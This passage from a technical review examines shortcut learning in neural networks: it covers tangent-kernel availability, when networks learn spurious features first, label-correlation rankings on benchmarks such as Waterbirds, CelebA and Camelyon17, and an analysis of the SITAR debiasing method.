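The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. In a very wide network, it stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs over the training examples. Under squared error, the part of the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

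Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to analyse networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a · μ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the ReLU network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times that of the core feature. The proof assumes little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU kernel by a quadratic. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

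Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, turn the kernel into a measure of availability for real datasets:

availability of g = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

The vector g lists the value (−1 or +1) that a feature assigns to each training image, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. Availability is high when g lines up with the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

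Their theory concerns linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. A cluster's eigenvalue grows with its share of the data, and images that match the shortcut form the largest clusters, so the network learns those first. It can still favour them after training ends. If the clusters have perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin and an average variance of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data ends up with a weight of 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. With no variation inside the clusters, both weights would be 1. This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because these are the weights of the best linear predictor and so involve no more reliance on the shortcut than the statistics justify.

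### How availability changes with correlation

When Lim and colleagues raised the correlation between a shortcut and the label, the shortcut's availability, or how easily it is learned, also rose. This partly supports the ordering assumption. But availability can also change while the correlation stays fixed. They added a patch to the corner of MNIST digits that indicated the right class 95% of the time, and enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised its availability.

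The table shows how much higher the shortcut's availability was than that of the true labels after 1,000 training steps, under two loss functions.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| MNIST with patch | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
| CelebA | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Waterbirds | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |

The clearest result comes from ColorMNIST. Lim and colleagues left the digit labels unflipped, so shape agrees with every label and colour with only 95% of them, yet colour is easier to learn. Ranking features by label correlation would put shape first and treat it, rather than colour, as the shortcut.

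The evidence from photographs is weaker, partly because the uncertainty for Waterbirds under cross-entropy is three times the gap. Lim and colleagues also derived the Waterbirds "shortcut label" from the network's predictions rather than from the background. It counts an image as a waterbird only if it shows a waterbird on water, so it differs from the true label only for the 56 waterbirds on land, or about six images in the random sample of 500 used to compute availability. For CelebA, the two labels differ only for blond men, or about four images in 500.

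In a separate test, they did measure the background alone, using smaller birds and a network without pretraining. The background had lower availability than the true label, although the network's test predictions mostly followed the background. They explain this by saying that the network first learned to call every bird a landbird, the majority class, and that the true label is closer to that constant answer than the background is. A measure of early learning can therefore miss a shortcut that the network learns second.

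Availability also depends on the network's earlier training. In one set of cat and dog photographs, the animal's colour was the shortcut. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, colour was more available than the true label in the early and late phases of training. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout. The correlation between colour and label was the same in both cases.

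### A condition for learning the shortcut first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature before the core feature:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

Here α is the share of training examples whose spurious attribute matches the label (unrelated to SITAR's noise strength). β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the tangent kernel. Each measures how far a training step on one example moves the outputs for other examples through that feature.

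The condition compares how fast the two features grow at the start of training, when the network's average output is zero. At that point, the gradient of the logistic loss moves the output towards each example's label with an average magnitude of ½. The core feature matches every label in this model, so it grows at a rate of β_c/2. The spurious feature matches the label in a share α of the examples and opposes it in the remaining 1 − α, so it grows at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2.

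If the classes are balanced, the shortcut's label correlation is 2α − 1 and the core feature's is 1. A shortcut that matches 80% of labels has a label correlation of 0.6, so a correlation ranking places it well below the core feature. But if β_s = 3 and β_c = 1, the network learns the shortcut at a rate of 3 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the core feature. On a shortcut-conflicting example, the output therefore moves towards the wrong class at a rate of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With these strengths, the network would learn even a shortcut with a label correlation of 0.34 faster than the core feature. If the strengths were equal, the network would learn any shortcut that has exceptions more slowly than the core feature.

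The condition is hard to apply in advance because Fazla and Hashemi leave the strengths unknown. They also assume that separate parts of the network process the two features, and their theorem covers only an initial period of training. Their check on a toy dataset supports the trade-off more than the exact threshold, because they multiply the inputs by the strengths, and by the kernel's definition the strengths should then appear squared.

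A ResNet-50 showed the predicted order on Waterbirds. When its outputs for the bird and the background were tracked separately on images of landbirds on land, the outputs for the background settled much faster.

### Varying the complexity of the shortcut

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) define a feature's difficulty by the computation it requires. Their inputs are strings of −1s and +1s. One group of positions determines the core feature, another determines the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. The label always equals the core feature, and the spurious feature agrees with it in a fraction λ of examples. The core feature's label correlation is therefore 1 and the spurious feature's is 2λ − 1, so the ordering assumption is false whenever λ < 1.

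The experiments use two families of features. A parity feature of degree d is the product of the values at d positions, so identifying only some of those positions doesn't improve a network's predictions. A staircase feature is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to d terms, so a network can learn it one term at a time. Learning time grows exponentially with d for a parity but only polynomially for a staircase.

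For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculate how strongly the first gradient step favours the relevant positions over the noise. If s and c are the degrees of the spurious and core features and n is the length of the input, the ratio between the two features is roughly

(2λ − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

up to constants. In one of their main experiments, with s = 4, c = 10 and λ = 0.9, the lower label correlation costs the shortcut a factor of 0.8, while its simplicity gains it a factor on the order of n³. As in the condition from Fazla and Hashemi, correlation is only a multiplier.

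Learning the shortcut then slows learning of the core feature. Once part of the network predicts as well as the shortcut allows, most examples already have a low loss, and the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size, which is 36% at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99.

The experiments used a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data. Simple shortcuts delayed learning the most, but even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature delayed it substantially. Correlation strength made little difference up to a threshold, above which the delay rose sharply. The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. With a limited dataset, the slower learning led to worse final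 performance.

Ranking input coordinates by label correlation would also miss a parity shortcut or any other exclusive-or relation. Nothing in an unsupervised VAE's training objective encourages it to give the product of the positions its own dimension.

### Finding shortcuts through errors and early training

Debiasing methods that give more weight to shortcut-conflicting examples often rely on ease of learning instead of label correlation, selecting examples that conflict with whatever a network learns first.

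JTT (Just Train Twice) briefly trains an ERM model and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with those examples repeated, on the assumption that most of them conflict with the shortcut.

**LfF** trains its biased network alongside the final one. The biased network's loss emphasises examples it already classifies easily. An example gets more weight in the final network's training when the biased network's loss on it is high relative to the final network's loss.

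SPARE clusters each class's examples by a network's outputs early in training, when the examples that match an easy shortcut should already be separable from the others. It then samples the smaller clusters more often for the rest of training.

These methods can find a shortcut that correlates less with the label than the core feature does, provided that the network learns the shortcut clearly earlier. Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and SPARE in settings that meet this condition and in settings that don't. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples that are both flagged and shortcut-conflicting, divided by the number that are either. If a method flags 100 examples and 60 of them are among the dataset's 100 conflicting examples, the score is 60/140, or 0.43.

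Both methods successfully identified conflicting examples on parity data with a much simpler shortcut, where the network follows the shortcut almost completely before it starts to learn the core feature. On staircase data, the network learns parts of both features from the start, so its errors never reflect the shortcut alone. The best Jaccard score on this data stayed below 0.5, and giving the flagged examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

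The same happened on a set of Domino images, which join two pictures, one showing the core feature and the other the spurious feature. Some Domino datasets pair trucks and cars with the digits 0 and 1, which are very easy to tell apart, but Qiu and colleagues made both features harder for this test. They argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work because the spurious features in them are much simpler than the core features.

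Fazla and Hashemi also extend their model to give each example its own feature strengths. A conflicting example with a very clear core feature may then never move towards the wrong class, so a method that looks for early errors would miss it.

### Four combinations of correlation and ease

Label correlation and early training therefore fail under different conditions. The table assumes that each feature has its own latent dimension and that one feature is clearly easier to learn than the other.

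| | Shortcut easier to learn than the core feature | Shortcut harder to learn than the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut more correlated with the label** | Both detectors find the shortcut | Label correlation finds the shortcut; early training points to the core feature |
| **Shortcut less correlated with the label** | Early training finds the shortcut; label correlation points to the core feature | Both detectors point to the core feature |

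In the standard ColorMNIST, where some labels are flipped, color is both more correlated with the label than digit shape is and easier to learn. A detector's success on this dataset therefore doesn't show which of the two properties it needs.

When the shortcut is less correlated with the label but easier to learn, errors early in training are a better signal than label correlation. The parity experiments and ColorMNIST without flipped labels fit this case, and Waterbirds probably does too.

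Label correlation is the appropriate signal when a shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label than the core feature is, but harder to learn. For example, a faint scanner texture might match the diagnosis more often than an obvious but unreliable symptom does. A briefly trained network would use the symptom, so its errors would mark patients with unusual symptoms. A fully trained network may switch to the texture, and its errors could then help reveal the shortcut. None of the experiments in this section covers this case, because Hermann and colleagues always made the shortcut at least as available as the core feature, and Qiu and colleagues always made the core feature perfectly predictive.

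If the shortcut is both less correlated with the label than the core feature and harder to learn, as digit shape presumably is in MCOLOR, neither signal identifies it. Ordinary training may then do little harm, since both properties favour the core feature. A debiasing method that relies on either signal would suppress the core feature and push the network towards the shortcut.

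## Correlation rankings measured in real datasets

Researchers can set how strongly a synthetic feature correlates with the label, but they have to measure the correlations in the benchmarks used to evaluate debiasing methods. They can use group annotations to rank the factors themselves, such as bird and background, or a trained encoder to rank latent dimensions. These rankings can disagree because an encoder may spread one factor over many dimensions.

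### Background and gender

When the shortcut and the label each have two values, Pearson's coefficient follows directly from the four group counts. Let a and b be the numbers of images in the first class with the first and second value of the shortcut, and let c and d be the corresponding numbers for the second class. Then

correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

In the Waterbirds training set, with landbirds as the first class and land as the first background, the background's label correlation is

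(3,498 · 1,057 − 184 · 56) / √(3,682 · 1,113 · 3,554 · 1,241) = 0.87

In CelebA, with non-blond hair as the first class and men as the first gender, gender has a label correlation of

(66,874 · 22,880 − 71,629 · 1,387) / √(138,503 · 24,267 · 68,261 · 94,509) = 0.31

Sagawa and colleagues give the total size of each training set and the size of its smallest group. Pal and colleagues give the sizes of two more groups in each set. Subtracting these three group sizes from the total gives the size of the remaining group.

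The core feature's correlation with the label is 1 in CelebA, because the hair annotation is the label, and close to 1 in Waterbirds, where only labelling errors lower it. The ordering assumption is therefore false for the factors in both datasets.

Labelling errors could reverse the order only if they were common. In Waterbirds, the background disagrees with 5% of the labels in each class, so about 5% of the labels in each class would have to be wrong before the true species correlated with the label as weakly as the background does. In CelebA, about 29% of the hair labels would have to be wrong.

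| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images where the shortcut matches the label | 95.0% | 55.1% |
| Shortcut's label correlation in training | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| The same, with equal total weight for both classes | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Shortcut's label correlation in the test set | 0 | 0.26 |
| Core feature's label correlation in training | Close to 1 | 1 |

Equal class weights matter here because SITAR corrects its scores for class imbalance. They raise both correlations, but they leave the core feature ahead.

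CelebA's correlation of 0.31 looks low for a shortcut that reduces the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 41.1%. This is partly because Pearson's coefficient cannot reach 1 when two binary variables have different base rates. Women make up 58% of the training images, but only 15% of the images show blond hair. Even if no man in the dataset were blond, the correlation would be only 0.36, which is close to the measured value. A classifier can use gender to rule out blond hair for almost every man. This greatly lowers accuracy on the few blond men, but a coefficient computed over the whole dataset barely reflects that harm.

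Sagawa and colleagues deliberately removed the correlation between background and label from the Waterbirds test set, so the background is spurious in the sense that this correlation is unstable. In CelebA, gender's correlation with hair colour falls only from 0.31 in the training set to 0.26 in the test set, so comparing the two official splits would barely reveal that gender is a shortcut. It counts as one because people judge that it shouldn't determine predictions of hair colour, and because accuracy on the worst group drops when it does.

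### How filtering changes the correlation

These figures apply to the standard training sets. For their experiments on pixels, Pal and colleagues removed every example that conflicted with the shortcut, which raises the shortcut's correlation with the label to 1 in both datasets. This removes 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) in Waterbirds and 73,016 images (45%) in CelebA.

Pal and colleagues describe the remaining images as the two majority groups, which is accurate for Waterbirds but not for CelebA. The largest group in CelebA is non-blond women, and the filter removes all of them. This leaves only non-blond men and blond women, so gender predicts hair colour perfectly. The correlation would be much weaker in an unfiltered collection of celebrity photographs.

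Their other CelebA task departs further from the original data. The label is whether annotators found a face attractive, and the shortcut is whether the person is smiling. The filtered training set consists of 37,479 attractive faces that are not smiling and 31,956 unattractive faces that are. Pal and colleagues again call these the majority groups, though together they make up only 43% of the official training set.

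In the unfiltered test set, 56% of the attractive faces are smiling, compared with 44% of the unattractive ones, a correlation of 0.13 between smiling and attractiveness. Filtering turned this weak positive correlation into a perfect negative one. The result is a demanding test of robustness, because the shortcut misleads a model on most test images, but it provides no evidence that naturally occurring shortcuts have high label correlation.

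### Where the shortcut ranks among latent dimensions

The ordering assumption could still hold for latent dimensions, which are the only place SITAR needs it. Müller and colleagues report the broadest measurement in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*. They ranked the dimensions of a beta-VAE on six datasets, once by class separation (Wasserstein distance) and once by classifier weights. The table shows the rank of the dimension that encodes the shortcut.

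| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by class separation | Rank by classifier weights | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Patient's position | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Lemon Quality | Zoom level | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| ASVspoof (real and faked speech) | Silence at the start | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 | 3 | 32 |

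Neither score is a Pearson correlation, but class separation should rank dimensions similarly in a two-class task. If a dimension's distributions in the two classes differ only in their means, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between those means. Label correlation also increases with that difference when the dimensions have equal variance, and Müller and colleagues tune their models to keep the variances similar.

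The shortcut ranks high in every dataset. A dimension chosen at random would rank in the top three only 9% of the time with 32 dimensions, and 30% of the time with ten. The ranking is therefore informative, even in Waterbirds and CelebA, where the core factor correlates more strongly with the label than the shortcut does. The encoder evidently represents the shortcut in a prominent dimension of its own.

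A program that always chose the top-ranked dimension would find the shortcut in three of the six datasets if it ranked by class separation, but only in ColorMNIST if it ranked by classifier weights. Müller and colleagues don't report what the dimensions ranked above the shortcut encode. In CelebA, two dimensions rank above gender, and they might encode hair colour, another shortcut such as lighting, or a mixture. If they encode hair colour, a method that penalises dimensions in order of rank would suppress hair colour, the core feature, more than gender, the shortcut.

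The results therefore support giving a human judge a shortlist of three dimensions, since the judge can reject the valid features whether the shortcut ranks first or third. Automatic selection depends heavily on the order within the shortlist, and that order is not reliably correct.

The length of the shortlist is uncertain. Three is the lowest rank that a shortcut took in these six datasets, and Müller and colleagues didn't fix that cutoff in advance and test it on new data. They also note that the dimension encoding a shortcut can change between training runs, but the table gives only one model per dataset and doesn't measure how much the ranks vary. All six datasets contain a shortcut, so the results don't show how often a judge given three harmless dimensions would wrongly flag one as a shortcut.

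In some of the datasets, the shortcut also correlates with the label more strongly than it would in ordinary data. In their version of ColorMNIST, Müller and colleagues gave 99.5% of the images the colour assigned to their group and coloured the rest at random. In the COVID-19 dataset, all the positive X-rays come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so an image's source always matches its label. The source is visible in the images because the patient's position differs between the two collections. Source and disease correlate equally with the label here, so any difference in how their latent features rank comes from the encoder.

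### Gender first or gender third

Pal and colleagues report a better result for CelebA, where the gender dimension of their beta-VAE has a much higher label correlation than all the others. This result and the colour dimension in ColorMNIST are their direct evidence for the ordering assumption.

On the same dataset, Müller and colleagues found that gender ranked third, using the official training split and 128 × 128 pixel images. Pal and colleagues don't state which training split they used for their CelebA figure. The filtered split is more likely, because they used it in their pixel experiments, with 64 × 64 pixel images, but they may have used the full dataset for this illustration.

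The choice of split would make a large difference. Suppose that a latent dimension z encodes gender and nothing else related to hair. Its correlation with the label is then the product of two correlations:

Corr(z, label) = Corr(z, gender) · Corr(gender, label)

On the standard split, the second factor is 0.31, so a pure gender dimension cannot score higher than 0.31, however clearly it encodes gender. On the filtered split, the second factor is 1, so the same dimension could score close to 1. A score well above 0.31 would mean that either the data were filtered or the dimension also encodes hair colour.

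If the figure comes from filtered data, it shows only that gender was easier for the encoder to isolate in one dimension, not that gender is the better predictor. That would still help SITAR on the filtered data, but it wouldn't contradict the third-place ranking that Müller and colleagues found on the full dataset. The models also differ in architecture, so the simplest way to resolve the question would be to repeat the measurement with one beta-VAE design on both splits.

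We can use the same product to roughly interpret the ColorMNIST score. Colour has a label correlation of 0.8 in that dataset, so if the top dimension encodes only colour, its score of 0.72 implies a correlation of 0.9 between the dimension and colour. Of the two figures, only this one comes from a dataset where the shortcut is known to be the stronger factor in the training data, and it is stronger only because of the flipped labels.

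### Camelyon17 and the hospital that predicts nothing

Camelyon17-WILDS is a benchmark of small image patches from breast cancer patients' lymph nodes. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another, and hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Pal and colleagues state that these differences make the hospital spuriously correlated with the label, and that SITAR uses the resulting variation's correlation with the label to find and suppress it.

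The construction of the benchmark contradicts the first of these statements. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this version of the dataset, reports selecting normal patches at random so that each hospital had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches in every split. The probability of a tumour is therefore one half at each hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't improve a prediction. The correlation between hospital and label is zero, whatever numbers are used to encode the three hospitals.

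*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise describes the training set of 302,436 patches and the test sets as class-balanced. The balance comes from the sampling. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) estimates that about 95% of the patches in a slide are negative. The hospital doesn't correlate with the label in this benchmark, but a team that gathered patches without balancing them could well end up with more tumours from one hospital than from another, which would create a correlation.

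A latent dimension that encodes only the hospital's staining must have zero label correlation over the training data, so SITAR can't distinguish it from an irrelevant dimension.

Staining can still hurt a classifier even when it doesn't predict the label. Suppose tumour tissue looks darker than normal tissue at every hospital, and one hospital's slides are darker overall. A classifier with a fixed darkness threshold works at the hospitals where it was trained and fails at the one with darker slides. It fails because the input has shifted. The darkness dimension correlates with the label because it carries valid information about tumours.

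A true spurious correlation could also exist between slide and label. The designers balanced the classes within each hospital but not within each slide, and some slides contain far more tumour than others. For example, a hospital could have two slides, one supplying 400 tumour and 100 normal patches and the other supplying 100 tumour and 400 normal patches. Its classes would be balanced, but the slide would predict the label for 80% of patches, a correlation of 0.6. SITAR could detect a colour difference between the slides, but that difference need not resemble the differences between hospitals that the benchmark tests.

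SITAR reached 83.3% accuracy on unseen hospitals, compared with 81.6% for ERM, and the reported spread of SITAR's result is 2.1 percentage points. A gain of this size could come from reduced sensitivity to colour, from the general effect of adding noise, or from chance. Correlating each latent dimension with both the hospital and the label would show whether the penalty affects the dimensions that encode staining, but Pal and colleagues don't report these correlations.

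### Posters, faces and voices

Colour, gender and background are single, well-known shortcuts, whereas *FiLoRA* covers many features at once, with annotations that mark each feature group as core or spurious. Its datasets include MM-IMDb, for predicting a film's genre from its poster and plot; CREMA-D, for recognising emotions in recordings of actors; and RAVDESS, which contains emotional speech and song.

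The ranking uses mutual information instead of Pearson's coefficient. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the feature:

I(feature; label) = H(label) − H(label | feature)

H is the entropy, in bits when the logarithm has base 2. Unlike Pearson's coefficient, this measure doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered or require a linear relation. On the training counts above, it ranks the features in the same order as label correlation. Knowing the background in Waterbirds removes 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label, and knowing gender in CelebA removes 0.08 of the 0.61 bits. Knowing the core feature removes essentially all of the uncertainty.

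Among the annotated groups, several of the 20 most informative are mostly spurious, but others are mostly core. The order depends on the dataset:

- In MM-IMDb, groups for the poster's appearance and for the environment tell more about the genre than several mostly core groups for expression and configuration.
- In CREMA-D, the look of visual surfaces and visual effects is more informative than tiny facial movements, although the movements have a closer connection to emotion.
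- In RAVDESS, the mostly core expression groups and the mostly spurious visual surface groups are about equally informative.

The first two results agree with the ordering assumption for the groups they compare, but core groups also appear at the top of the ranking, so not everything there is spurious. The assumption isn't useful in RAVDESS, because a small change in the estimates could reverse the order.

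*FiLoRA* also compares the core and spurious features as whole sets, measuring how well each set separates the average feature profiles of different classes. On Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, the two sets score almost the same, and on MM-IMDb and RAVDESS the spurious set sometimes does as well or better. On ordinary distance between the profiles, the core set scores slightly higher on all three datasets. The two sets appear to predict the label about equally well here, so predictive strength is a poor basis for telling them apart.

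The way the annotations were made may bias the rankings. For each dataset, multimodal language models looked at samples and wrote about 1,000 instructions on which features to focus on and which to ignore. The separability analysis counts the feature groups in these instructions, and the mutual information appears to be based on similar annotations. If so, the rankings reflect what a language model mentioned about a film or recording, not direct measurements of the poster or voice. A model that tends to mention dark colours when it sees a horror film would make colour look more informative than it is.

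### Is every word correlation spurious?

In text, a single word can serve as a feature, and its correlation with the label is easy to compute. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues treat the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as the shortcut, because crowd workers often used them when writing contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain one of these words and have a second sentence that follows from the first.

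Gardner and colleagues (2021) take a much broader view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. Their reason is that meaning depends on context, so no word should reveal the label by itself. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that whether a word carries information about the label is a separate question from whether a model's prediction should stay the same when the word changes.

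In a toy dataset, every review is "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad", and "good" and "not bad" count as positive. The words "good" and "bad" are equally common. If 10% of the reviews with each word contain "not", the presence of "good" predicts the label correctly in 90% of reviews and has a label correlation of 0.8. If half contain "not", the correlation is zero. In both cases, swapping "good" and "bad" reverses the correct label of every review, and a classifier that ignored which word appeared would do no better than chance.

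Under the broader definition, the correlation of 0.8 is an artefact of how rarely people negate "good", and it would vanish in a dataset with more negations. This fits the idea that a spurious feature has an unstable relation to the label. But a debiasing method shouldn't necessarily make the classifier insensitive to the word, because the core feature is the combination of "good" and "not", and a model must read both words to compute it.

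Whether a ranking can be wrong also depends on how "spurious" is defined. If every word correlation counts as spurious, a list of words ordered by label correlation contains no core features, so the ordering assumption holds trivially. If words such as "good" count as core, they will appear at the top of the list alongside artefacts such as "nobody", and someone has to separate the two.

### Features from a language model

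Sparse autoencoders offer a richer set of text features than single words. They convert a language model's internal activations into a long list of latent dimensions, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the dimensions correspond to a concept that a person can name. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 dimensions to look for unexpected correlations in text datasets.

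They correlated the dimensions with each other and not with a class label. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for two features that occur independently and 1 for two that occur only together:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of documents that contain feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. Many strong correlations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so Jiang and colleagues kept only the pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning. To test the method, they hid ten generated texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. It recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them inconsistently.

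In 5,000 internet comments, dimensions for offensive language co-occurred with dimensions for race, gender and religion. A toxicity classifier trained on such comments could learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Jiang and colleagues also searched the post-training data for Tulu-3, a language model. They found that math prompts in a particular format co-occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answer, and that the model had learned this pattern. The answer corresponds to the class label in an image task because it is what the model learns to produce.

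Jiang and colleagues expect the user to read the top pairs, look at the texts in which both features occur, and judge which correlations matter. In a large collection of ordinary web text, for example, question-and-answer features occurred together with software features simply because the collection includes a popular forum for programmers.

The prompt format in Tulu-3 also suggests a kind of shortcut that label correlation tends to miss, one that is rare but highly predictive. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of the documents in a dataset with two equally common classes, and always in the same class. The phrase predicts the label perfectly whenever it occurs, so learning it would improve a model's predictions on those documents. But its label correlation over the whole dataset is only 0.10, lower than that of a balanced feature that matches the label 56% of the time.

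## What happens to debiasing when the ranking is wrong

A method that penalises features by label correlation treats the top-ranked feature the same way whether it is a shortcut or a core feature. This can greatly raise or lower accuracy on new data. A small linear model shows both outcomes exactly, and SITAR's results show how closely real networks match it.

### A linear example

In this hypothetical example, a label and two features each take the values −1 and +1 equally often. The stronger feature has a correlation of r₁ = 0.7 with the label, so it agrees with the label 85% of the time. The weaker one has a correlation of r₂ = 0.5 and agrees 75% of the time. The features are independent given the label, so their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

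A least-squares classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ trains on these features after each has received fresh noise with variance α²r². This is SITAR's noise without its consistency loss. The average squared error is lowest when

(1 + α²r₁²) w₁ + r₁r₂ w₂ = r₁

r₁r₂ w₁ + (1 + α²r₂²) w₂ = r₂

Solving these equations gives, up to a positive factor that both weights share,

w₁ ∝ r₁ · [1 + (α² − 1) r₂²]

w₂ ∝ r₂ · [1 + (α² − 1) r₁²]

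w₁ − w₂ ∝ (r₁ − r₂) · [1 − (α² − 1) r₁r₂]

The weights are equal at α² = 1 + 1/(r₁r₂) = 1 + 1/(0.7 × 0.5) = 3.86, or α ≈ 1.96. When the two features disagree, the classifier follows the one with the larger weight, which is the stronger feature below this noise level and the weaker feature above it.

Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data, while the core feature stays as reliable as before. The table gives the test accuracy.

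| | α below 1.96 | α above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature is spurious | 10% | 75% |
| Stronger feature is core | 85% | 10% |

The correlations are from MCOLOR, where colour is both the stronger feature and the core one. Training accuracy, measured without noise, falls from 85% to 75% in both rows, so it can't be used to detect that the ranking is wrong.

Adding SITAR's consistency loss with weight λ changes α² in these formulas to α²(1 + λ). At α = 1, the classifier switches features once λ exceeds 2.86. With ColorMNIST's correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, it switches at λ = 2.5. SITAR did no better than ERM at λ = 0 and much better from λ = 1 upwards, so the linear model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but only roughly predicts the threshold.

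With equal noise on both features, w₁ − w₂ is proportional to (r₁ − r₂)(1 + α² + r₁r₂), which is positive at every noise level. The classifier therefore never switches to giving the second feature more weight. This matches the ColorMNIST experiment by Pal and colleagues, in which equal noise failed.

The comparison of equal and scaled noise is the best evidence that SITAR's scores matter, because it changes only the scores. But colour is the stronger feature in that dataset by design, so the result shows only that the ranking helps when it is right. Equal noise also adds more noise in total, so shuffling the same scores among the dimensions would have been a cleaner control.

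### Weakening the colour shortcut

Pal and colleagues also varied the share of ColorMNIST training images whose colour matches the label, without retuning any settings. Shape's label correlation stayed at 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy on data like the training set, then accuracy under shift.

| Share with matching colour | Colour's label correlation | ERM | JTT | LfF | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
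| 50% | 0 | 74.4 / 73.8 | 55.3 / 56.3 | 59.8 / 58.5 | 68.8 / 69.9 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 73.8 / 66.7 | 63.2 / 53.6 | 68.5 / 64.3 | 69.7 / 70.2 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 83.2 / 27.3 | 74.7 / 61.2 | 69.1 / 69.6 | 72.1 / 71.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 70.8 / 70.3 |

SITAR's accuracy under shift stays near 70% in every row. It does not rely on colour even in the last row, where colour predicts every training label. JTT and LfF fail completely in that row because they have no conflicting examples to reweight.

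The first two rows matter most for the ordering assumption, because colour correlates with the label less than shape does. The 50% row is the less informative of the two. Colour there carries no information about the label, so a classifier has no reason to switch to it however heavily SITAR penalises shape. That row may also involve no shift between training and test. ERM's score of 0% in the last row means that no test image there had a matching colour, which suggests that the test sets reverse the colour correlation in the training sets, and reversing 50% leaves it at 50%.

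At 70%, a switch to colour would be possible and would lower test accuracy. For correlations of 0.5 and 0.4, the linear model switches once α²(1 + λ) exceeds 6, and α = 1 with λ = 10 gives 11, so it would switch. A classifier that followed colour would score about 30% on a mirrored test set. SITAR scored 70.2%, so the ranking of the factors did not cause it to follow colour.

Pal and colleagues explain the result at 50% in two steps. The consistency loss doesn't remove the noisy dimensions, so their signal stays available as long as the classifier responds similarly to clean and noisy values. Without a shortcut, the scores are also more evenly distributed, so no single dimension gets a heavy penalty. The first step is weak on its own, because responding similarly to clean and noisy values usually means relying less on the dimension. The second is more convincing, but it applies to data without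 a shortcut, and colour is still a usable shortcut at 70%.

Both rows could also be explained by the encoder spreading shape over many dimensions, each with a low score. If it used 16 equal dimensions, each would have a label correlation of 0.5/4 = 0.125, against 0.4 for a single colour dimension. Colour would then get about ten times the penalty weight of any shape dimension, and the linear model would keep relying on shape at every noise level. The ordering assumption would hold for the latent dimensions even though it is false for the features. The scores vⱼ at 70% would show which explanation is right, but Pal and colleagues report only accuracies for this experiment.

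On this explanation, SITAR succeeds because colour is compact and shape isn't, so it should fail on data like MCOLOR, where the compact feature is the core one. If shape again fills 16 dimensions, the linear model stops using colour once α²(1 + λ) exceeds 1.15, a much lower threshold than the 3.86 that applies when each feature fills one dimension.

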